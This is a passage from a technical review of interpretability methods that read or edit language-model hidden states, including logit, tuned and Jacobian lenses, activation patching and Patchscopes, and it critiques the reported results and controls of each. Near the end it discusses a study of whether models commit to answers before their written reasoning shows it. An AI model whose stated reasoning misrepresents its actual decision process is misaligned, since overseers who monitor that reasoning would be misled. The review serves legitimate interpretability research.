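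Direct readouts show the same difference. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead rises above its final value at some intermediate layer and then falls, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that later layers in small models correct an overshoot from earlier layers, though they haven't tested this by intervention. If they are right, a readout taken before the correction can accurately reflect the state at that layer and still overstate the final lead.

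### Suppression of a right answer in the last layers

Late suppression might also explain some wrong answers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3. Most models did little better than guessing, but linear classifiers trained on the layer states at the end of the word recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. The classifiers were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

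Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last feed-forward network, 9 in the last attention layer and 8 in the last feed-forward network. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward network added 7.5 points, nearly all of the growth. They conclude that late components suppress a count the model has already computed.

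The growing gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The averages include only prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap has to end up positive. The gap can also grow while the right answer gains probability. If the wrong answer rises from 10% to 60% and the right one from 5% to 30%, the gap grows by 25 points even though the right answer becomes six times as likely. Training a classifier to find the count at the end of the word also doesn't show that the count reached the answer position in a form the unembedding could use.

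The figures for the last feed-forward network are better supported because only the final norm comes after it. If the readout uses that norm, reading out the state just before the network gives the same result as running the model with the network's output set to zero at that position. For earlier components, the readout still omits how later components would respond.

Activation patching gave some further support to the suppression explanation. In Qwen2.5-3B, restoring the clean output of one head in the last layer moved the model away from the right count, by 10 to 15% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Datta and colleagues consider patching less precise than the logit lens for isolating suppression. Removing the suppressing components and checking whether the models count better would test their explanation more directly.

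### What a small total effect leaves open

A small total effect shows that the output hardly depends on a component when the rest of the model is free to respond. It doesn't show what the component did in the clean run. Measuring the direct effect as well narrows the possibilities:

| Direct effect | Total effect | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Later components already cancel the contribution, a backup replaces it, or the norm rescales the rest |
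| Small | Large | The component works mainly through later ones |
| Small | Small | The component is unused on these prompts, is an idle backup, or has indirect effects that a backup replaces or that cancel out |

Rushing and Nanda point out that it isn't clear what the "true effect" of a component would be when it is both active and compensated for. Total effects can still help find the main parts of a mechanism. Importance tends to be concentrated in a few components, so one that is partly compensated for often still stands out, though borderline components may fall on the wrong side of a cutoff. To limit artefacts, Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalization scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

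Further interventions can separate the explanations in the first row. Holding later components at their clean outputs prevents them from compensating, but the resulting combination is unnatural because they act as if the missing component were still there. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main name-copying heads and froze the backup heads their ranking had found, the correct name's lead fell sharply. The original loss was only 0.28 logits because the backups had compensated, so it understated what the three heads contributed in the clean run.

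## Maps that stand in for the skipped layers

A translator is a compromise between direct readout and full-forward injection. It replaces the remaining layers with a simple map, usually a single matrix. The tuned lens uses a matrix trained to match the model's output. The Jacobian lens computes its matrix from the effects of very small changes to the state, so it is more closely related to injection.

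### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to fix the failures of the logit lens. It fits the matrix A and the vector b of the general lens formula separately for each layer:

p_tuned(h) = softmax(U norm(A h + b))

The vector b supplies the constant offset that direct readout omits, and A corrects for the change of format between layers. Training starts from direct readout and adjusts A and b to minimise

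average over many tokens of KL(p ‖ p_tuned(h))

where p is the model's real output at the same position. The model itself doesn't change. Because the translator has to match the model's output and not the actual next word, it gains nothing from learning things about the text that the model doesn't know. It does gain from guessing what the later layers will work out.

Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took less than an hour to train on a machine with eight graphics processors. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than direct readout throughout. It also gave interpretable predictions in the layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where direct readout had failed, and was much less biased towards particular tokens.

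A translator usually works on neighbouring layers too, with only a modest loss, and it can still work after the model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues used translators fitted to LLaMA 13B on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. On ordinary text, the KL from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators fitted to Vicuna itself, and they found no significant difference on conversations.

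### Whether the tuned lens and the model respond to the same edits

A translator could predict the output well from features that the remaining layers ignore. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the directions that matter most to the tuned lens and tested whether they also matter to the model. They defined the influence of a direction v as

influence of v = average of KL(p_tuned(h) ‖ p_tuned(h with v erased))

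where erasing v means setting the state's component along v to its average over the data. Their method, causal basis extraction, finds the most influential direction, then the most influential one perpendicular to it, and so on. They then erased each direction from the model's own states at every position, ran the remaining layers and measured the KL from the clean output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rankings of directions by their influence on the lens and on the model had a correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and little on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least important directions moved its output by at least 0.002 bits.

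This doesn't show that the lens's and the model's predictions change in the same way. Erasing a direction could raise the probability of *dog* in the lens and of *cat* in the model, with the same KL for both. To check this, Belrose and colleagues ran a second test on Pythia 160M. They took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's components along them with those from another, randomly chosen text, one position at a time. They then used a weighted cosine to compare the resulting changes in log-probabilities in the readout and in the model's real output. A value of 1 means both changed in the same direction.

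The agreement was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for direct readout. But each lens had its own ten directions, so the two were tested on different edits. Some of the tuned lens's advantage may come from the directions rather than from its predictions.

### From a very small injection to the Jacobian lens

The link between a readout and an injection is clearest when the injected change is tiny. For one prompt, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the last state with respect to h. The entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the last state's i-th entry changes with the j-th entry of h. If an experimenter adds a small vector δ to h, then

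F(h + δ, context) ≈ F(h, context) + J δ

The error shrinks faster than δ, so J gives the effect of any very small injection on that prompt. Software computes J by working backwards through the layers, as in attribution patching.

In the earlier model with the tokens *yes* and *no*, the remaining layer adds the first coordinate to the second, so the rows of J are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Erasing the first coordinate of the state (2, 1) means adding δ = (−2, 0). This gives J δ = (−2, −2), which is exactly the change the injection produced. The prediction holds even for a large edit because the layer is linear.

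Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from these derivatives. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They averaged the derivatives over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each:

J_avg = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂(last state at t′) / ∂(state at t)

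p_J(h) = softmax(U norm(J_avg h))

The average covers the state's own position and every later one, since attention can carry a change forward. A token ranks high in the readout if states like h tend to make the model say it, either now or further on. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default lens stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the method, gives an example using an open 34-layer Gemma model and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Direct readout shows *spider* and *legs* only after layer 26. The J-lens ranks *spiders* first from layer 22 to layer 24, then words like *legs* and *claws*. *Spiders* would be an odd next word, but it is a useful step towards the answer.

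### Why the averaged derivative does not reproduce the remaining layers

The derivative describes the effect of a very small change on one prompt. The J-lens averages this derivative over many prompts and multiplies the entire state by the average, so its output can be far from what the remaining layers would compute.

The J-lens misses anything the later layers add regardless of h, because its derivative is zero. In the *Rome* and *Paris* model, the remaining layer adds (5, 0) whatever the state is. J is therefore the identity, and the J-lens gives *Rome* 43%, the same as direct readout, instead of the model's 65%. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens has no b to supply the missing (5, 0).

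Updates that do depend on h can disappear too. In most current models, a feed-forward network normalises its input first, so doubling h doesn't change the network's update. The derivative of that update along h is therefore zero. If only this network remains, then

J h = h + 0 = h

and the exact derivative from the prompt itself gives back direct readout, however much the network really adds. Averaging over other prompts breaks this cancellation, but it doesn't restore the missing update.

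A linear map based on derivatives misses effects that only a large change to the state would trigger. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, x − 3), where x is an entry of the state. At x = 1 its derivative is zero, but raising x to 5 makes it output 2. The same problem arises in the stable regions described earlier, where the derivative can be close to zero even if a larger edit would change the answer.

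Averaging can hide effects that differ between prompts. If a direction raises a token's logit by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing. Gurnee and colleagues average on purpose, because the derivative from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how it is using the word in that prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a compromise that sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster and combines the results with weights.

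### Predicting the output and predicting an edit

The tuned lens has a different weakness. It can attribute information to the state that comes from elsewhere. Suppose the *Rome* and *Paris* model also receives prompts about the Eiffel Tower. On these, the measured state is (1, 4), and the remaining layer adds (0, 5), copied from the earlier position, so the last state is (1, 9). A translator can match the model's output exactly on both kinds of prompt from the measured state alone.

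When we inject (1, 4) into the Colosseum prompt, the layer still copies (5, 0) from the word "Colosseum", so the last state is (6, 4). The table shows the probability of *Rome*.

| State at the measured layer | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens | Injection into the Colosseum prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the prompt's own | 65% | 43% | 65% |
| (1, 4), from the Eiffel Tower prompt | 22% | 26% | 60% |

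The translator is perfect on ordinary runs but badly wrong about the injection. It has learned to associate a low first entry with an Eiffel Tower prompt, so it adds what the layer would have copied on such a prompt. The J-lens gets both percentages wrong, but the derivative behind it correctly predicts that lowering the first entry of h by 2 lowers the first entry of the last state by exactly 2, from 8 to 6.

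Gurnee and colleagues saw this kind of skipping ahead in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question that leads through *Mars* to the answer *red*, the J-lens showed *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. The tuned lens showed *red* from 38% of the model's depth onward.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, offers a similar explanation. Regression finds whatever tends to accompany a concept by the last layer, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The reviewer argues that a tiny push is too small to trigger that later processing. This is slightly overstated, because the derivative includes the later layers' response as long as that response is roughly linear, as in the *yes* and *no* model.

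The tuned lens remains the better choice for estimating the final output. In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, it came closest to the model's real next-token distribution at every depth. The J-lens had a higher KL divergence from that distribution than even direct readout through most of the network.

However, much of the tuned lens's success in early layers came from its bias term b. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's matrix was almost the identity, so removing b made the lens nearly the same as direct readout. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in these layers, though more exactly only its correction does, since the state still enters the formula. An early tuned-lens readout can therefore look sensible partly because b supplies a good average guess.

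### Swapping an unspoken step in a question

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens by injection on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step. Each token w has a direction v_w in the lens, found by multiplying its unembedding row u_w by the transposed average derivative:

v_w = J_avgᵀ u_w

To exchange a concept s for a concept t, they measured how much of each direction the state contains, swapped the two amounts and left everything else alone:

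V = [v_s v_t], c = V⁺ h

h′ = h + V (c with its entries swapped − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which separates the two amounts even when the directions overlap. If the state contains 5 units of *spider* and 1 of *ant*, the edited state contains 1 unit of *spider* and 5 of *ant*. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

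They tested 50 such questions and counted a swap as successful if the top token became the answer that fitted the new concept. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They edited every token position, so the remaining layers couldn't recover the old concept from an unedited position.

The direction for *spider* might also contain some of the direction for 8, so the swap could be changing the answer directly. To test this, they also swapped the answers' own directions. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model still had to work out the answer from the new concept.

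In another control, Gurnee and colleagues made a separate estimate of each intermediate concept by averaging states from prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each estimate into a combination of at most 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically held only 10 to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, or 6% when they also held the relevant J-lens components at their clean values.

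They also tried the same swap on several questions about one concept. For example, exchanging *France* for *China* should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present.

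A concept can also be easy to read without having much effect on the output. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages without naming their language, then replaced one language concept with another, for example *Spanish* with *French*, while the model read the question that followed. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readouts about as often in both tasks, but the swap affected the answer only in the first.

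### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods more broadly on six sets of prompts, where each prompt had a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the next token. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other methods did on all six sets. Its lead over direct readout was modest on two sets, including the multi-step factual questions, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last.

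They then used each lens's directions for edits. On the multi-step questions, erasing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much (measured by KL) as erasing either other lens's direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also succeeded more often in all three Claude models. These tests suit the J-lens, which is meant to find concepts the model may use later, just as the next-token comparison suits the tuned lens.

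According to the review, a J-lens restricted to the current token only mildly outperforms direct readout in these tests. Most of the full J-lens's gain therefore comes from counting effects on later positions, which direct readout does not measure. Gurnee and colleagues themselves find the logit lens very useful in practice and say it captures much of the same content as the J-lens in later layers.

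According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the J-lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readouts are noisy, and later ones converge towards the model's output. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token, so its best match for *photosynthesis* was *phot*.

### Replications on other models

The reviewer, who had received an advance draft, tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers. They fitted the lens on 25 sequences instead of 1,000, which saved a lot of computation because each sequence takes as many backward passes as the state has entries. Gurnee and colleagues had found that even 10 sequences were enough to beat the other lenses.

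The replication reproduced the results on multilingual prompts, for both reading and editing, and on prompts with typos. Swaps also had a weak positive effect on what the model said it was thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The multi-step factual questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. The reviewer suggests that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as *France* and *Paris* were closely related in the model. Swapping *France* may therefore have worked by changing *Paris*. The reviewer still accepts the paper's core claims and finds the paper's own evidence on such questions persuasive.

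The reviewer also warns that errors in the lens probably matter more for editing than for reading. If the lens direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction the model uses, the readout's raw score for the concept is half what it should be, which may still be enough to rank it first. But erasing the lens direction leaves 75% of the concept in place and also changes the state in an unrelated direction. Strengthening the edit to remove more of the concept makes this side effect larger.

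A self-described beginner got worse results on GPT-2, after fitting the J-lens on up to 150 sequences and comparing it with direct readout on 60 prompts. The J-lens ranked the model's top next token lower than direct readout did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. This is roughly as expected, since the J-lens also did worst on this measure in Claude. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the next few tokens, by 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 Small, which is more surprising because it is supposed to capture later effects.

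Even so, nobody in that experiment looked for unspoken intermediate concepts or edited any states, and direct readout works unusually well on GPT-2. Excluding the first 32 positions from the average improved the J-lens's early ranks about twentyfold, so a few unusual positions can badly distort a small fit. The experiment is a reason to check the lens on each new model, but it provides little evidence about whether the swaps work.

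Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared the J-lens with direct readout on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. In 29 cases where a false statement in the prompt led the model to a wrong answer, the J-lens placed the true answer in its top ten 25 times and direct readout did so 21 times. With so few cases, the difference could be chance (p = 0.125). It also depends on the cutoff, because the J-lens ranked the true answer eighth or ninth in all four extra cases.

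In the 25 cases, Davide and Collovà then erased the direction of the false answer while the model wrote its reply. An automatic check, which they consider unreliable, found 13 corrections with the J-lens and 12 with the plain unembedding row. Human annotators confirmed 11 corrections with the J-lens and none with three control directions. This is evidence that the corrections depend on which direction is erased, though 18 of the 25 prompts used the same kind of misleading wording. It doesn't show that the J-lens is better than the unembedding row for this edit.

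### Directions for changing an output and for changing a step

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found that the best lens for an edit depends on the edit's purpose. They compared two directions for each word in the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-it: its J-lens direction and its unembedding row, which the logit lens uses.

They first tried to set the output directly by scaling a word's direction to the norm of the last position's state and adding it to that state. When they used the word's unembedding row as the direction, the word became the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. The J-lens direction reached that level only from layers 22 to 30.

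The J-lens direction should raise the word's score fastest when the change is tiny and the effect is averaged over many prompts and over later positions too. Here the change was very large and had to affect the same position. An unembedding row can reach the output along the residual path without passing through the remaining layers, so this edit works mainly through what the previous section called a direct effect.

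The ranking reversed when the aim was to change what the model reasons from. On questions about capitals, Zahedi and colleagues swapped one country for another at the country's position. With the J-lens swap at its best layer, the model answered with the new country's capital in 73% of cases, compared with 2% when the swap used unembedding rows at the same layer. For products and the companies that make them, the figures were 45% and 16%.

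Both kinds of swap worked at most 7% of the time on antonyms and translations, while copying the entire state from a prompt with the new word worked in 80 to 88% of cases. The state therefore contained the information, but neither lens had the right direction for it. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower in the J-lens at their own position. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves a word's consistent effects, and that a word with many senses has few of these until the context settles which sense applies.

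They also tested prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The J-lens shows *Texas* at the word "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the last position. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the new state's or country's capital.

| Edit | U.S. cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city's position, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
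| The same swap, unembedding rows | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at its position | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last position, J-lens directions | at most 8% | at most 22% |

*Texas* is readable at both positions, but the model seems to compute the capital from the copy at "Dallas". Swapping *Texas* for *California* at the last position made the model answer *California*, so the edit did affect the output, but not through the computation of the capital.

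These results come from one small model, tested on questions it already answered correctly and words that fit in one token. The researchers also chose the best layer for each swap, but choosing it on half the pairs and scoring on the other half changed the rates by at most 5 percentage points.

Copying the whole last-position hidden state from a question about Oakland changed the answer at layer 25 and later, where swapping only the name of the U.S. state had failed. The copied hidden state also contains whatever else the model has already computed about California, possibly including its capital.

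## Running a state inside a different prompt

Copying a whole state from one question into another requires no edit to the state, because the new prompt already changes what the remaining layers take in from other positions. If h comes from a source prompt S and the run is on a target prompt T, the output is

p_T(h) = softmax(U norm(F(h, context of T)))

When T differs from S, this output shows what the remaining layers do with h in a different context. For example, injecting the state for a country's name at the position of x in "The capital of x is" tests whether the model can produce the capital from that state. In such a run, information specific to the source prompt can reach the remaining layers only through h.

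### The settings of a Patchscope

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of experiments by their settings. The experimenter chooses a source model, prompt, position and layer, which together determine h. The experimenter also chooses a target model, prompt, position and layer, and a map f to apply to h. A hook injects f(h) into the target run. In the simplest case, f(h) is h itself.

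Many of the methods described so far correspond to particular settings.

| Method | Map f | Target prompt | Target layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct readout | None | Any | Last |
| Tuned lens | Fitted matrix and offset | Any | Last |
| Jacobian lens | Averaged derivative | Any | Last |
| Putting a state back | None | Same as source | Same as source |
| Zero ablation | Replaces h with zeros | Same as source | Any |
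| Patchscope with a new prompt | Usually none | A different one | Any before the last |

The target prompt doesn't matter in the first three rows because no attention layers remain after the target layer to bring in information from its other positions. With an earlier target layer, the choice of prompt can change the prediction.

### From "Wales" to Diana

In one example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took Vicuna 13B's state at the last token of the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" after each of the early layers. They injected each state at the same layer of a prompt that lists three other names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder, x. The model then continued the pattern by describing what the injected state represented.

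| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title for female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her humanitarian work |

The state at "Wales" seems to take in more of the preceding words with each layer. Direct readout shows little of this, since it works poorly in early layers and gives scores for single tokens instead of a description.

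The layer 6 result is good evidence that the state identifies Diana, but not that it contains her dates, because later layers may have retrieved those from her identity. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the injection can add information, and they claim only that the model can decode the information from the state with the help of that computation.

When the test was repeated with 200 well-known and 200 obscure names, the similarity between the model's descriptions and Wikipedia's rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. The method may cause the fall, because injecting at a later layer leaves more of the placeholder's own early states in place, and the model can attend to them while it writes the rest of the description.

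### Where the answer comes from

The *Rome* and *Paris* model shows that the target prompt can badly distort the result of an injection. If we inject a state of all zeros into the Colosseum prompt, the remaining layer still adds (5, 0), and the model gives *Rome* a probability of 80%. That answer comes entirely from the target run, since the injected state contributes nothing.

A useful control is to keep the target prompt and change the source. In the earlier injections into the Colosseum prompt, (3, 4) gave *Rome* 65% and (1, 4) gave it 60%. Only those 5 percentage points are due to the difference between the states.

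The remaining layers can also supply an answer that neither the state nor the target prompt contains. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 12 kinds of fact. For example, they might inject the state at "States", from a text that mentions the United States, into the prompt "The largest city in x". For companies, injection produced the chief executive's name in 48% of cases, compared with 5% for a linear classifier trained on the states. Injection did significantly better than the classifier on six of the 12 tasks.

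However, the experiment used only facts that GPT-J could already complete. A state that only identified the company could therefore be enough, because later layers could recall the answer. The classifier couldn't use those layers, and for six of the tasks it had fewer than 40 examples. The scoring also favoured injection, which counted as correct if any target layer led to the answer within 20 tokens. So the experiment shows that these states identify their subjects well in a different prompt, but not that they contain the facts.

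The same problem is worse when the target is a larger model. States from Vicuna 7B generally produced better descriptions when injected into Vicuna 13B than into Vicuna 7B itself, but the larger model may have stored facts that the smaller one lacks.

Where the answer comes from matters less if the aim is to improve the output. On 46 questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", Vicuna 13B could answer each half but got only 20% of the full questions right. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 36%. Moving the state from the end of the company's description to the point where the other half of the question needs a name raised it to 50%. For that last result, a question counted as correct if any combination of source and target layers gave the right answer, so a user who had to choose the layers in advance might do worse.

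### Predicting several tokens ahead

Injection into an unrelated prompt slightly predates the Patchscopes framework. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used it to test whether a single state in GPT-J contains information about more than the next token. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the state at "in" leads to *New*, but it might also contain information about *York*.

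They compared four methods. Two were linear maps trained on states, one to predict the last layer's state at the later position and the other to predict the token directly. The third injected the state into generic prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The fourth replaced the prompt's words with ten vectors trained to make the model predict the later tokens. The table gives each method's best accuracy, in per cent, at matching GPT-J's continuation of 1,000 test passages.

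| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to the last state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

The high scores for the next token came from the last layers, where little computation remains. For later tokens, the learned prompt worked best with states from around layer 14 of 28.

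The comparison isn't quite fair for these later tokens because, according to the paper's formula, the injected run also receives the real tokens before the one it has to predict. When it predicts the fourth token, it has already received the first three, while the linear maps get only the state. This probably explains why accuracy rises with distance for the fixed prompt and falls for the linear maps. Predicting *York* after *New* takes little information from the injected state. A baseline that used only the frequencies of adjacent tokens scored 20.1% on the second token, almost the same as the fixed prompt.

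The learned prompt's 48.4% is harder to explain this way. Its vectors are the same for every passage, so they can't contain the answer to any particular one. But training may have tuned them to help the model continue common phrases. Injecting states from unrelated passages would show how much of the score depends on the state. The linear maps give some independent evidence, because their 29.2% came from the state alone.

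The Patchscopes experiments predicted the next token using a target prompt made of a few random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself. This prompt contains no information about the source text, so it's unlikely to supply the answer. From layer 10 upwards, in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this method matched the model's actual top token more often than direct readout or a fitted linear map did. In the first ten layers, it did no better than direct readout, and the linear map did slightly better than both.

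Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the linear map a tuned lens, but they fitted it by least squares to the final state, not to the output distribution, so the result doesn't show that injection beats the original tuned lens. In LLaMA 2 13B, target prompts made of different sets of random tokens gave similar results, while a target prompt of padding followed by a single token was generally less effective.

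### SimLens and the two-token context

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimLens*, go further and remove nearly all of the context. Their method runs the full prompt up to some layer and keeps the states of only two tokens. One is the start token, a marker at the beginning of the input. The other is the last token of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer. (The paper calls it the "candidate answer token", although by this definition it isn't one of the possible answers.) The remaining layers then run on these two states:

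p_SimLens(h) = softmax(U norm(F(h, start token)))

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the start token's state is the same for every question. Everything specific to the question must therefore come through h. The remaining layers can still process h, but they can't retrieve anything from the question's own words, and no target prompt can supply the answer.

The table compares SimLens with direct readout on three sets of questions, at the layer where SimLens did best.

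| Model | Questions | Layer | SimLens | Direct readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | ARC (science) | 24 | 70.6% | 20.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | BoolQ (yes or no) | 16 | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | HeadQA (medicine) | 19 | 43.6% | 16.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | ARC | 26 | 75.4% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | BoolQ | 21 | 84.6% | 10.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | HeadQA | 20 | 51.2% | 30.6% |

Guessing between *yes* and *no* would be right about half the time, so direct readout must have scored 0.0% because it ranked some other token first. It may still have ranked the right answer above the wrong one, which the accuracy score doesn't measure.

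Ma and colleagues compared each method's best layer on three newer models by scoring candidate answers, and found that SimLens and direct readout differed by at most 1.1 percentage points. SimLens's main advantage is that it usually reaches similar accuracy at an earlier layer. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it was 39.6 points more accurate than direct readout on ARC. A tuned lens trained on ARC also reached 70.6% in LLaMA-7B, but only at layer 29, and it did worse than SimLens when tested on the other two sets.

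In LLaMA-7B, SimLens scored 24% on ARC at layer 12, which is no better than guessing, and 66% at layer 16. The information needed for the answer may reach the last position between those layers. Direct readout didn't start to improve until layer 21, so for several layers the last state seems to have contained information that the remaining layers could use but the unembedding couldn't decode.

Removing the start token as well lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average and by 38 points on HeadQA in Vicuna. Attention weights must sum to one, and in the full prompt the last position often gives most of its weight to the start token. Without that token, all the weight falls on the last state, which doesn't normally happen in these layers. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the start token contains part of the answer.

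A second ablation replaces the second token with the correct option's token. This scores 61.4% on ARC, compared with 48.2% for a wrong option and about 25% for random numbers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the token anchors the answer's meaning. But inserting the correct option may give the answer away, so this test can't show how much the original state contained.

The main comparison used models that Ma and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same kinds of task. They also tested LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B without this tuning, and SimLens still beat the other readouts at most layers.

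### Two methods on 8,864 reasoning steps

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) compared direct readout with Patchscopes on a larger scale. The paper examined whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. It used direct readout at the end of each step to find the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3.

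To check this measure, they applied Patchscopes to 8,864 steps from three models on seven sets of problems. The middle figure in the last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Result | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only Patchscopes finds the answer | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Only direct readout finds the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that direct readout is conservative, meaning it misses some commitments but almost never yields a false one. This assumes that Patchscopes is right when the methods disagree, but the target prompt or the later layers may have supplied its answer, as the earlier examples show.

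The 0.0% in the middle layers is also weak evidence of caution. A test that never found the answer would score 0.0% there too, and it would agree with Patchscopes whenever Patchscopes found nothing. Direct readout may have almost never found the answer at this depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, over 80% of the rise in the answer's probability usually came in the last 13% of the layers. Separate counts of how often both methods found the answer and how often neither did would show whether direct readout was finding it in the middle layers.

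At the final layers, the methods disagreed on a quarter of the steps. Direct readout after the last layer should match the model's output, and Li and colleagues confirm that its top token does so over 99% of the time. A Patchscope that injected the state after the last layer would have to match the output too. So if "final layers" means the last one, the Patchscope must have worked differently, perhaps by injecting the state at an earlier layer or by using another rule for finding the answer.

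Disagreement between the two methods fell only from 24.4% in the middle layers to 23.8% towards the end. It should have fallen further if skipped layers had caused most of the earlier disagreement, so it seems more likely that the methods were measuring different things throughout.

Direct readout and injection could give different results even if both worked perfectly. In the middle of written reasoning, the next token is often a word like *therefore*, so a model that had settled on its answer would still give that answer little probability as the next token. Direct readout would correctly measure the next-token prediction but understate what the state contains. Injecting the state into a target prompt that called for the answer could make the model output it. But the same prompt could also cause the model to work out or guess an answer that the state did not contain.

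One control that can help separate these possibilities is to inject a state from a different question and count how often the original question's answer still appears. Another is to also score a plausible wrong answer, as Zahedi and colleagues did when they looked for answers before the model had written any reasoning. On puzzles, the correct answer ranked first somewhere in the question for 7% of items with direct readout and 5% with the Jacobian lens. The wrong answer ranked first for 16 to 20%, so the few correct readings aren't evidence that the model had already solved the puzzle.

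Li and colleagues also infer that their figure for how well the reasoning matches the model's commitments is a lower bound. This doesn't follow even if direct readout is conservative, because missing an early commitment makes the written reasoning look more faithful than it is. Suppose a model settles on its answer at step 3 of 10 and writes it at step 8, but direct readout detects the commitment only at step 6. The readout and the text then disagree only at steps 6 and 7, so measured agreement is 80%. The model's actual commitment disagrees with the text from step 3 through step 7, so true agreement is 50%.

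The paper also includes an injection test, in which Li and colleagues removed the answer's unembedding direction from the last position's state and let the model generate a new response. In the most striking case, this changed whether the answer was correct on 11 of 20 planning problems. But they tried four strengths and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability. A strength of 1 erases the component, while a strength of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. Some runs at strengths of 5 and 10 collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer, which suggests the edited states were far outside the normal range.

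### English words in multilingual models

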